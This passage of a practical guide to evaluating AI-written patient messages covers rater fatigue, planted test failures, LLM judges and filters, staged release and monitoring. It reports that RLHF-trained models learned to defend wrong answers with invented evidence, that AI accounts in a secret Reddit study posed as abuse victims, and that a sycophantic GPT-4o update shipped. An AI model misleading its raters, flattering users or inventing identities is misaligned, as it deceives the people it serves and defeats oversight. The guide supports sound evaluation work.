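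For the stories, 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and earned twice as much if they decided correctly. The researchers tried two versions of the training, one with a scoring model built from judgements on this task and the other with a scoring model built from general preferences between chatbots.

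| Share of wrong answers that readers approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific scoring | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General scoring | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. On the programming task, the share of wrong programs that people approved rose by 18 percentage points. Some of these programs were harder to read, and others avoided the common errors that people look for.

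In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later identified serious problems with the training. The software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The scoring models didn't see the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed these faults and used a newer model. In the version with general scoring, training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was learning to mislead.

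The critics reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human readers. They accept that training a model to please people can reward it for misleading them. Still, the original study is now poor evidence about how much ordinary training rewards models for misleading people.

The criticism matters less for the study's findings about raters. Even before the training, experienced readers who were paid for correct judgments approved more than 40% of the wrong answers in the table. They had three minutes to read stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is too little time for most people. A rater with 200 messages to check against a fact sheet may be similarly short of time.

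The screening loop can make the problem worse even if the model isn't trained. If raters let well-written errors through, a prompt that produces them is more likely to survive than one that produces clumsily written errors. The claim-by-claim check is a good defence against this.

### Tired raters and rare failures

The clinic's rubric has grown to 15 questions, so rating 200 messages takes 3,000 answers. If the prompt is good, nearly all of them will be "yes". Raters who have passed 150 messages in a row may start to skim and stop expecting to find problems. Airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, and people rating messages could easily do the same.

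There is little direct evidence on how quickly people tire of rating persuasive text. Khanna and colleagues recommended that their students label no more than 20 conversations a day, as a precaution, but didn't measure whether the limit helped. At that pace, four raters would need five days to rate 200 messages twice each, with a different person giving each rating. The clinic's messages are shorter than scenes from a reality show, so its raters could try 40 a day in two sessions. Each rater should get the messages in a different random order, so that the same ones don't always come last.

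### Training, experts and patients

Training probably improves agreement, but the evidence is indirect. Khanna and colleagues trained their students with examples, gave them a manual and monitored their work, and the students' agreement reached a kappa of 0.429. The online raters in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues had only a page of instructions with one-line descriptions of the tactics, and they agreed at close to chance level. But the two groups read different texts and answered different questions, and neither project compared trained and untrained raters on the same material. In the DeepMind study, laypeople who received definitions and examples still disagreed with the professors. The clinic should check whether the borderline examples in its rubric improve agreement on messages that the raters haven't discussed.

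Separate questions make disagreements easier to interpret. Sap and colleagues asked whether each post was offensive and, separately, whether it was racist. Black and white raters differed slightly on how offensive the anti-Black posts were but not detectably on how racist they were. A single question about whether a post was "toxic" would have combined these judgments. For the clinic, a message rated condescending and one flagged for a wrong date need different corrections, and different people should have the final say on them.

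Clinicians are the right people to check medical advice, but the case for using other experts is weaker. Research on campaign messages offers no evidence that communications consultants can tell which appeal will work, and it isn't clear that a psychologist's view of a borderline guilt appeal should overrule a patient's.

Patients are the best judges of whether a message feels insulting or pushy to people like them. They are much less suited to checking facts, since people in the political conversations hardly noticed when a model's claims were made up. The results from *ModelCitizens* support including patients from several groups, because staff could be too lenient about one group and too strict about another. Patients who volunteer to rate messages may like the clinic more than most patients do, so the clinic should invite some who have turned down the vaccine before.

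### Planted test items

The clinic plants known failures to estimate its overall detection rate, and these can also show which kinds of fault its raters miss. Many online studies include simple attention checks, and Sap and colleagues used three in their larger survey. Such checks can identify people who aren't reading, but they don't show whether a careful reader would notice a subtle guilt appeal, so the clinic needs more realistic items.

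A team could make test items by taking good messages from its own prompt and adding one fault to each, keeping the length and style the same. Real failures from earlier versions of the prompt are even better. Someone who isn't rating should choose the items, and at least two people should agree beforehand that each one breaks the rubric. Raters should know that the batch contains test items.

If the raters catch 16 of 20, as in the earlier example, the breakdown matters more than the total.

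| Planted fault | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date, price or opening time | 10 | 10 |
| Guilt or exaggerated fear | 8 | 4 |
| Condescension | 2 | 2 |

Here the raters detected 80% of the planted faults overall, but only 50% of those involving guilt and fear. Eight guilt and fear items are too few for a precise figure (the 95% interval runs from 16% to 84%), but the clinic now knows where to focus its training and which faults need more test items. It can also compare the two halves of each session to see whether the sessions are too long, which they are if raters catch most of the planted faults before the break and few after it.

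The batch should also include some harmless messages that look suspicious, such as one with a real deadline or an accurate warning about hospital care. Otherwise a rater could get a perfect score by flagging every message that contains a date.

Raters may catch a larger share of planted faults than of real ones in an ordinary batch. Adding 20 bad messages to 200 makes failures far more common than they would be in a good prompt's output, which may keep raters alert. The clinic should therefore treat the measured detection rate as optimistic, and plant a few bad messages in every later batch so that raters always have something to find.

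## Adding automated judges and filters

The clinic's raters can read only a few hundred of the 200,000 messages, but software can score them all. An operator can use a toxicity classifier, which only detects toxic text, or an LLM judge, which is a general language model that applies written criteria.

### How each program scores a message

Developers build a toxicity classifier by collecting texts that people have labelled and training a model to predict the labels. The classifier scores new text, usually from 0 to 1, and software flags any text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. An LLM judge instead receives a prompt containing the message, a criterion and a question, such as "Does this message make the patient feel like a bad person? Answer yes or no." The operator can add a criterion to the judge by writing a sentence, whereas a classifier needs new labelled examples.

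A judge's answer can also be converted into a score. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested judges at Google and used the probability that the model's next word would be "Yes" as the score. Lowering the score needed to flag a message catches more bad messages but also flags more good ones.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Perspective API, the classifier behind most of the toxicity figures given earlier, scales its scores to a collection in which half the texts are toxic. Few real collections are half toxic, so a score isn't the chance that a message is harmful. The classifier also doesn't account for who is writing to whom, and it processes only the first 501 characters. In one test, it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

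An LLM judge can use the patient's record and the clinic's fact sheet, so it has a better chance of catching "Even at 78 you can manage a phone call", which contains no rude words. But it may do worse with a long list of rules. When Thomas and colleagues put four policies with 40 clauses into one prompt, accuracy fell by 2 to 14 percentage points compared with a separate prompt for each policy, and it fell most for the last policy. Newer models probably do better, but the clinic can avoid the problem by asking its 15 questions one at a time.

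### Wider testing and blocking

Before release, an automated judge lets the clinic test far more outputs than people could read. The judge could score 10,000 messages, and the clinic could find which patient records produce the most flagged messages and send those messages to raters. The judge's mistakes are tolerable at this stage because people check the important cases, and the clinic can correct the overall failure rate for the judge's known errors.

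A filter applies the same scoring to each message just before it goes out, and holds back anything above the threshold. Unlike an instruction to use only accurate information, it doesn't change what the model writes. If it misses a harmful message, a patient receives it, and a false alarm may leave a patient without a reminder.

The clinic can store its one-off messages, score them overnight and have someone look at the flagged ones in the morning, whereas a chatbot's filter has to work within moments.

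### Which toxicity services are still running

Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it stopped accepting access requests after February and won't help users move to another service. The closure matters beyond online forums because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used the API to evaluate their models, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

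Hartmann and colleagues review the main alternatives.

| Tool | How an operator gets it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open model | Covers seven languages, and scores swearing as toxic whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free, over the internet | Has 13 fixed categories, and the model can change behind the same name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models | The operator writes the policy, so results depend on its wording |

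An updated model can score the same text very differently. When researchers rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. An operator who wants to compare this year's messages with next year's should therefore use an open model and keep a copy of the exact version. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will help researchers interpret old results but can't be used to score new messages.

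### How well judges match people

Automated judges do well on clear cases and much worse on borderline ones. Akbulut and colleagues' judge of manipulative cues was right 94.8% of the time on replies that experts considered clear examples. On a set of difficult cases, it matched lay raters only 57.3% of the time.

Three other projects checked judges on related tasks. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had a judge decide whether a model's reply broke a particular rule. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had one choose the more persuasive of two arguments. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used one to classify how models respond when a user disagrees with them.

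| What the judge had to decide | Match with people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Does a reply contain a manipulative cue? (clear cases) | 94.8% | Akbulut and colleagues |
| The same question (borderline cases) | 57.3% | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Does a reply break this rule? | 86.7% | *EUDAIMONIA* |
| Which of two answers is more manipulative? | 84% | Eshuijs and colleagues |
| Which of two arguments is more persuasive? | 72% | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |
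| What became of the model's claim? (four options) | 44.9% | *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* |
| Did the model keep its claim or drop it? | 85.2% | *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. On the rule-breaking question, people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time, and the judge agreed with them nearly as often. The 84% for manipulation is less impressive because chance alone would have produced 77%, giving a kappa of about 0.3. The 72% for persuasiveness measures agreement with the majority of raters. That judge may be as good as a typical rater, but pairs of raters agreed on only 56% of arguments.

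The last two rows use the same judge and the same replies, limited to those that two people had labeled the same way. Reducing four options to two nearly doubled the judge's agreement with the human labels, which is a good reason to use yes-or-no questions.

Eshuijs and colleagues also measured how well judges separate manipulative answers from plain ones when they see one answer at a time. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulative answer gets a higher manipulation score than a randomly chosen plain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Across nine tactics, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.893 and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.859. Both had trouble detecting false credentials, where an answer uses jargon and unnamed studies to suggest expertise. Health messages are likely to have this fault.

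These averages overstate how well the judges perform, because they leave out the four tactics the researchers dropped. When the researchers pooled the other nine tactics, as a filter with a single threshold would, GPT-4.1's figure fell to 0.846.

Showing the judge a more honest answer to the same question raised the pooled figure to 0.876 when the answer came from adding a request for honesty to the prompt, and to 0.911 when it came from adjusting the writing model's internal calculations. A random second answer lowered the figure to 0.778, and answers from the adjusted model made the smallest judge worse. The clinic could give its judge a plain, approved reminder for comparison and test on known failures whether this helps.

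### Nine tests of persuasiveness

Researchers also use automated scoring to rank models by how persuasive they are. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests and ran them all on the same 15 models. In one test, the model tries to get a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, it rewrites a text to be more persuasive, argues for a false answer, or plays a con artist asking for money. GPT-4.1 mini played the person being persuaded in tests that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge.

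Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, and among the five most advanced models it was 0.00. When the researchers split each of these tests in half, the two halves ranked the models similarly, so random noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement between tests.

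Refusals partly explain the low correlation. Refused tasks scored zero, and leaving them out raised the average correlation to 0.34. That adjustment doesn't account for models that avoid the task without openly refusing. In the test with false answers, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64% of its paragraphs instead of arguing for it. When it did argue for the false answer, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A low score can therefore come from a model that persuades very well but usually declines to mislead.

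The type of task probably matters too. Scores on the five tests of rational persuasion were moderately correlated (0.56), while scores on the three tests of manipulation were almost uncorrelated (0.03). This split is only suggestive, because the researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the tests and none was statistically significant after correction. General ability also explained some of the correlation between tests, as removing its influence lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.15.

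Experiments on people gave more consistent rankings, though on a narrower task. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) surveyed 19,145 people about the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. Claude models were the most persuasive on both issues, and Grok was generally the least. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for the immigration policy by 22 percentage points, Grok 4 by 19 and a campaign video by 14. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information reduced its effect from 17 points to 13, although the same instruction had worked best in the earlier British experiments.

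The clinic shouldn't use a single persuasiveness score to choose a model or decide that one is safe. The clinic's own prompt may ask for something quite different from the test, and the score may mostly reflect what the model refused to do.

### A judge in a live review queue

In 2024, Thomas and colleagues reported a Google pilot that is the best-documented early trial of a judge in real work. Users had reported content as harmful under more than 20 policies, and reviewers usually found about 90% of such reports unfounded. For 30 days, a judge based on Google's PaLM 2 scored 2,700 reported items alongside the human reviewers, without affecting any decision.

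The judge could have removed 41.5% of the items from the queue with its threshold set to catch 95.1% of the real violations. If 10% of the 2,700 items were violations, it would have cleared about 1,120 items, including about 13 violations. This reduction is useful, but people would still have had to review more than half the queue.

In a separate trial, the judge highlighted suspicious words for reviewers who had volunteered to use the feature. The share of violations they caught rose by 9 percentage points from the previous two weeks, and the share of their flags that were correct rose by 11 points. They took about as long as before. Something other than the highlighting may account for some of the gain, since the trial compared two periods and used volunteers.

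Forum operators now use language models for similar work. A support thread at Discourse, which makes forum software, includes advice that people losing access to Perspective switch to the company's AI tools. This suggests wider use but doesn't show that the tools are accurate.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 0.5% of the clinic's 200,000 messages are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

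| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good | 3,980 | 195,020 | 199,000 |
| All | 4,880 | 195,120 | 200,000 |

Only 900 of the 4,880 flags (18%) are correct, because there are 199 good messages for every harmful one. The filter is still worth having, because it reduces the harmful share of sent messages from one in 200 to about one in 2,000. The same filter's flags would be correct 70% of the time if 5% of messages were harmful, and about 2% of the time if 0.05% were.

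An operator reading published accuracy figures can easily miss how much the share of correct flags depends on how common violations are. In a test where half the comments broke the rules, Google's best judge for hate speech caught 94.8% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the acceptable comments, so 88% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates and only 0.5% harmful messages, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

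Reading 4,880 flagged messages at a minute each would take 81 hours. The clinic could instead send those patients a fixed reminder that staff have already approved. If the filter flags a harmless message, the patient then still gets a reminder, but not a tailored one. But the clinic should compare how often the filter flags messages to different groups, or patients with certain names might always get the fixed reminder.

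Asking the model to try again until a message passes is riskier. Suppose some patients' records lead to a harmful message half the time. The filter passes 10% of the harmful attempts and 98% of the good ones, so about 9% of the messages that eventually reach these patients would be harmful.

### When the judge and the writer make the same mistakes

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The clinic could add one with the same error rates and flag a message whenever either judge does. If their errors were independent, the number of missed messages would fall from 100 to 10, but false alarms would roughly double to 7,880. If both judges missed the same messages, all 100 would still go out.

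The same problem can arise between the judge and the model that writes the messages. If both learned from similar text that a flu jab "halves the risk", the writing model may make that claim and the judge may pass it. Giving the judge the fact sheet, and telling it to fail any claim the sheet doesn't cover, reduces its reliance on its training. This helps less with guilt-tripping, because both models may treat a common sales phrase as normal.

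When the same tool filters training data and grades models, its errors can go unnoticed. Developers used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from training data, and researchers used it to grade models. It wrongly flagged a disproportionate amount of African American English, so filtering with it removed too much of that dialect. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a model with the same bias could then get a good grade because the grading tool shared that bias. The clinic would run a similar risk if it used one judge both to revise its prompt and to approve the result.

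Choosing a judge from another company may help, but there is little direct evidence on how much. Dementaviciute and colleagues didn't let any model judge itself, but they couldn't rule out that GPT-4o favoured the two models from its own developer. In one of their tests, GPT-4o agreed about as closely with a Claude judge (kappa 0.64) as with people (0.62). This gives no sign that the two judges shared many mistakes that people didn't make, although the comparisons used different texts.

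In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), language models that labelled persuasive tactics in product descriptions generally agreed with one another less than human raters did, especially on subjective tactics. The researchers counted a tactic only when all the models found it. That rule suits a study meant to keep false labels low, but a filter that used it would pass any harmful message that even one model missed.

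The clinic can use planted failures to check whether two judges make the same errors. Suppose each judge misses 10 of 50 planted failures. If their errors were independent, both would miss about two of the same messages. If they both miss eight, the second judge adds very little, and the clinic should read those eight to see what they have in common.

### Dividing the work

Ordinary software can check ages, dates and phone numbers, and an automated judge can apply the other questions to every message. People should decide the borderline cases.

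People also need to rate a random sample that includes messages the judge passed, because they won't find out what it misses if they read only the flagged ones. They should rate the messages before they see the judge's ratings. Thomas and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may bias people towards agreeing with it. Highlighted words are better shown only when people review flagged messages.

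Checking a sample of the passed messages, even carefully, can't confirm that the filter works as well as in the example. If people read 300 of them and find none harmful, up to 1% of all passed messages could still be harmful, which is nearly 2,000 instead of the expected 100. The clinic therefore also needs to test the judge with planted failures, as it does with its raters.

When a person and the judge disagree, someone else should review the message without assuming that the person was right. Google's researchers reviewed 100 such disagreements about hate speech and agreed with the judge in 49 and the human reviewers in 43. The other eight had too little context to decide. For violent extremism, they agreed with the reviewers in 50 cases and the judge in 34. The researchers weren't trained reviewers, but the results suggest that a judge can catch human mistakes, even though it also makes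 its own.

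## Releasing the prompt and watching what it sends

Two cases from 2025 show that a release can go wrong even when people check a model's output or behaviour first. In one, a research team said it read every comment before posting it. In the other, a company released a model even though some of its testers had sensed a problem.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

r/changemyview, the Reddit debating forum mentioned earlier, has almost 4 million members, who award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write comments there without telling anyone.

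*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes how the system worked. For some posts, one model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Other models drafted 16 replies, and an LLM judge chose one through a knockout tournament. An account then posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. The replies earned deltas 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 3% for human comments. These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the team dropped any post that had since disappeared.

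According to the same summary, a researcher reviewed every comment "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published". The forum moderators' announcement, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), lists some of what passed this review. Besides the trauma counsellor mentioned earlier, the accounts posed as a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment began "I'm a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape".

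In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments. The writer claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, in 42.9% of them and appealed to personal experience in 64.7%. The researchers checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. Some labels may still be wrong, but a language model has no personal experience, so hundreds of these comments probably contained a false claim about the writer.

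The reviewers most likely let these falsehoods through because they were looking for harmful content and didn't count an invented life story as harmful. The team's summary doesn't define "harmful" or "unethical". The reviewers knew that a model had written every comment, so they didn't need a fact sheet to spot the falsehoods. Tiredness is also an unlikely explanation, because the accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

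The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that the researchers later said none of the comments argued for harmful positions. That is hard to accept even on a narrow definition of harm. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

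Someone reading only the comments also couldn't have seen what was wrong with the prompts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt used to profile users, which included the claim that they had "provided informed consent", although nobody had asked them for it. Whoever approves a release should read the prompts as well as the outputs.

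The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the team switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again.

After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but it called the risks minimal and declined to oppose publication. The researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands.

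The researchers argued that they had to keep users unaware because real manipulators don't announce themselves. But the secrecy did harm that reviewers couldn't see in any single comment. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asks whether people will still trust that they are talking to humans on the forum. A clinic would risk its patients' trust in the same way if it sent friendly messages in the name of a nurse who hadn't written them.

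### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

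| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI had to weigh good figures against a few people's impressions. It chose the figures, and later described this as the wrong decision.

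Users' approval may have helped cause the fault as well as hide it. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. An operator who revises a prompt to please recipients, and then asks recipients whether they like the result, could make the same mistake.

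A health example shows why approval is a poor test. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about someone who pretended to have an eating disorder, told ChatGPT that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations. The model replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." A person who had the illness might well have given that a thumbs-up. One staged conversation doesn't show how often such replies occurred, but this one did what the user asked and was plainly dangerous.

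OpenAI monitored the new version for two days. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes. Most importantly, it said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when the figures looked good.

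The Zurich team seems to have lacked the right criterion, and OpenAI lacked a rule that gave its testers' doubts enough weight. The clinic has already added a question that invites such doubts: "Would you send it to this patient as it stands?" It also needs to decide what to do when a rater answers "no" but every other score is good. The safest rule is to hold the release until someone has investigated the objection and recorded why they accepted or rejected it.

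### What eight US states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They say it then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. FOX 13 News Utah's *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

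Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

These allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It cited parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

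The lawsuits concern long conversations, some of them with teenagers, so they are a poor guide to the legal risk of a flu reminder. But they also challenge OpenAI's public statements about safety, and any operator can make inaccurate statements of that kind. If the clinic's raters read 200 of 200,000 messages, the clinic could not truthfully say "our nurses check every message," but it could say "our staff tested this system and check a sample of its messages."

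### Laws and company policies

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

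This threshold excludes much of what the clinic's rubric would reject. If a message persuades a 78-year-old to have a vaccine that is good for her by making her feel guilty about her grandchildren, it probably causes no significant harm in this sense. If the same message persuaded someone with a dangerous allergy to the vaccine to have it, the legal question would be much more serious.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses companies that develop models, not those that only use them to send messages. It includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like the Act, defines such manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that tests before release should also count manipulative tactics, and say that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm across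 a society.

**United States.** The eight states are suing under their general consumer protection laws, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). Federal law similarly bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The test doesn't require significant harm, so a company could break US law by advertising a supplement with "only a few left" when its warehouse was full. How far these laws apply to a clinic or charity depends on the state and on whether the organization is selling something.

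A model's developer can impose stricter terms than the law does. Jaidka and Ahmed, citing the January 2025 version, report that OpenAI's usage policies restrict disinformation and false online engagement, and require operators to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system. The operators of the Zurich accounts used GPT-4o for some of their comments and told nobody, so the policy alone did not ensure disclosure.

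Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed manipulation or related behaviour in public documents about their models, and Google has published results from its manipulation experiments on Gemini 3 Pro. An operator can use these documents to help choose a model, but the clinic can't learn from them whether its own prompt produces acceptable messages. None of the laws described here specifies how many outputs to rate or when to stop sending them.

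### What warnings to recipients achieve

A warning can make people considerably harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave an opinion on a political topic, talked to a model that tried to change it, and gave their opinion again. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 and 15 topics.

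Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, a further group also learned which side the model would take.

Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 60%. The evidence was stronger in the first experiment (p = 0.001) than in the second, where the two versions of the warning gave p-values of 0.053 and 0.046. Naming the model's side made no detectable difference. People's general trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

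The 48% figure is an average of the proportional reductions across topics. The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The figure also comes from political conversations in which the model deliberately argued one side and the warning came immediately beforehand. Nobody has shown that a line at the bottom of a text message from a familiar clinic would have a similar effect.

It also isn't clear whether warnings make people more discerning or just more resistant to persuasion. The experiments didn't compare sound arguments with misleading ones, and Orchinik and Rand say the effect on beneficial persuasion still needs testing. If the clinic's reminder raises the share of patients who book by 4 percentage points and a warning halves that increase, 4,000 fewer patients out of 200,000 would book.

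The clinic should still tell patients how it writes its messages, but this drawback is a reason to choose the notice carefully. "A computer program wrote this reminder to encourage you to book. To speak to a nurse, call this number" is accurate and gives the patient a way to follow up. A general warning about manipulation might frighten people away from a truthful message. The clinic should test its messages with the notice attached, as was done with the AI labels on the GPT-3 vaccination messages.

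A warning also doesn't make a bad message acceptable. In these experiments, about half of the change in opinion remained despite the warning, and some recipients will never read it.

### Releasing in stages

The clinic has more reason to start small than OpenAI did, because it can't take back a text message, while OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o within about a day. The clinic could send 2,000 reminders to randomly chosen patients, wait two working days for problems to emerge, and then send about 10,000 a day for 20 days. If 1% of the messages had a fault that screening had missed, the first stage would expose about 20 patients to it, compared with about 2,000 if the clinic sent everything at once.

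The clinic should choose the first 2,000 patients at random. If it starts with those who booked quickly last year, it will hear from the people least likely to object.

Before sending the first message, the clinic should also record the model, settings, prompt and fact sheet it is using. It should then keep the exact text each patient receives. Without these records, it can't trace a complaint to its cause or find the other patients who received the same mistake.

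### Reviewing sent messages

A stored message that raters have approved can be wrong by the time it reaches the patient. A Saturday session it offers may have filled up, the booking link may have broken, or the software may have put one patient's name on another's reminder. Raters should therefore look at messages from the delivery log, exactly as patients saw them.

1. **Draw the sample.** Software picks 50 of the day's sent messages at random, whatever score the automated judge gave them.
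2. **Check each message.** Raters apply the full rubric, using the current patient record, fact sheet and timetable. They also try the link and the phone number.
3. **Record the result.** They note the type of fault, the words that caused it, and the patient's age group.
4. **Compare with earlier days.** Someone looks for a rise in any type of fault or in any group of patients.

If a fault affects 5% of messages, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including it on the first day. If it affects 1%, the chance is about 40%. At 0.1%, the chance is 5%, so raters would need about 20 days on average to see the fault once, and the campaign would be over by then. Daily review is therefore good at catching sudden, widespread failures, but the clinic needs other ways to find rare ones.

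### Collecting complaints

Between them, patients see every message, so they can notice faults that a sample misses. The clinic should make it easy to report a fault, for instance by letting patients reply PROBLEM to the reminder. Receptionists and nurses also need a simple way to log what patients tell them, because someone who turns up on the wrong day is more likely to complain at the desk than to fill in a form.

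As in the manipulation experiments, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The Zurich researchers report that users never raised concerns that AI had written their comments, though Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of the team's 34 accounts within two weeks. If only one in 50 recipients of a bad message complains, 20 complaints could mean 1,000 bad messages. The clinic won't know the ratio, but it can compare the number of complaints with the number from last year, when it sent everyone the same fixed reminder.

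The clinic shouldn't dismiss worried patients' complaints just because other patients are satisfied. In OpenAI's case, the favourable overall response hid a serious problem. The clinic should read each complaint alongside the message that prompted it, then search the log for similar wording.

Some patients can't complain because they don't know anything went wrong. A patient who wrongly believes the vaccine is unsafe for her will stay at home. The clinic can look for such cases by comparing booking and opt-out rates between groups and having nurses record every patient who arrives after a reminder but shouldn't have the vaccine. These records also provide some of the evidence about outcomes that raters can't get from the text.

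### Retesting after a change

When the model, prompt, data or software changes, the clinic has to repeat the checks that the change could affect.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model or its version | The whole screening, including the matched-prompt test for bias |
| The wording of the prompt | All the rubric's questions, on fresh outputs |
| The fact sheet or timetable | The claim check, including on stored messages not yet sent |
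| The type of patient | All the rubric's questions, on messages for the new group |
| The automated judge or its threshold | The test with planted failures |

Even a small edit to the prompt can have unintended effects. If the clinic tells the model to sound less urgent, the model may start leaving out the date of the last session. Raters therefore need to ask every question again after each edit, including those about faults the edit wasn't meant to affect.

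OpenAI's experience also shows the risk of testing changes only one at a time. Separate tests help show which change caused an effect, but the final test has to use the whole combination that patients will receive.

A provider may change its model without announcing it. A clinic that writes new messages each day could check for this by running its prompt on the same 100 invented patient records every week and comparing the outputs with earlier ones. The wording will vary even if the model hasn't changed, so the clinic should compare failure rates, length and the automated judge's scores.

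### A stop rule fixed in advance

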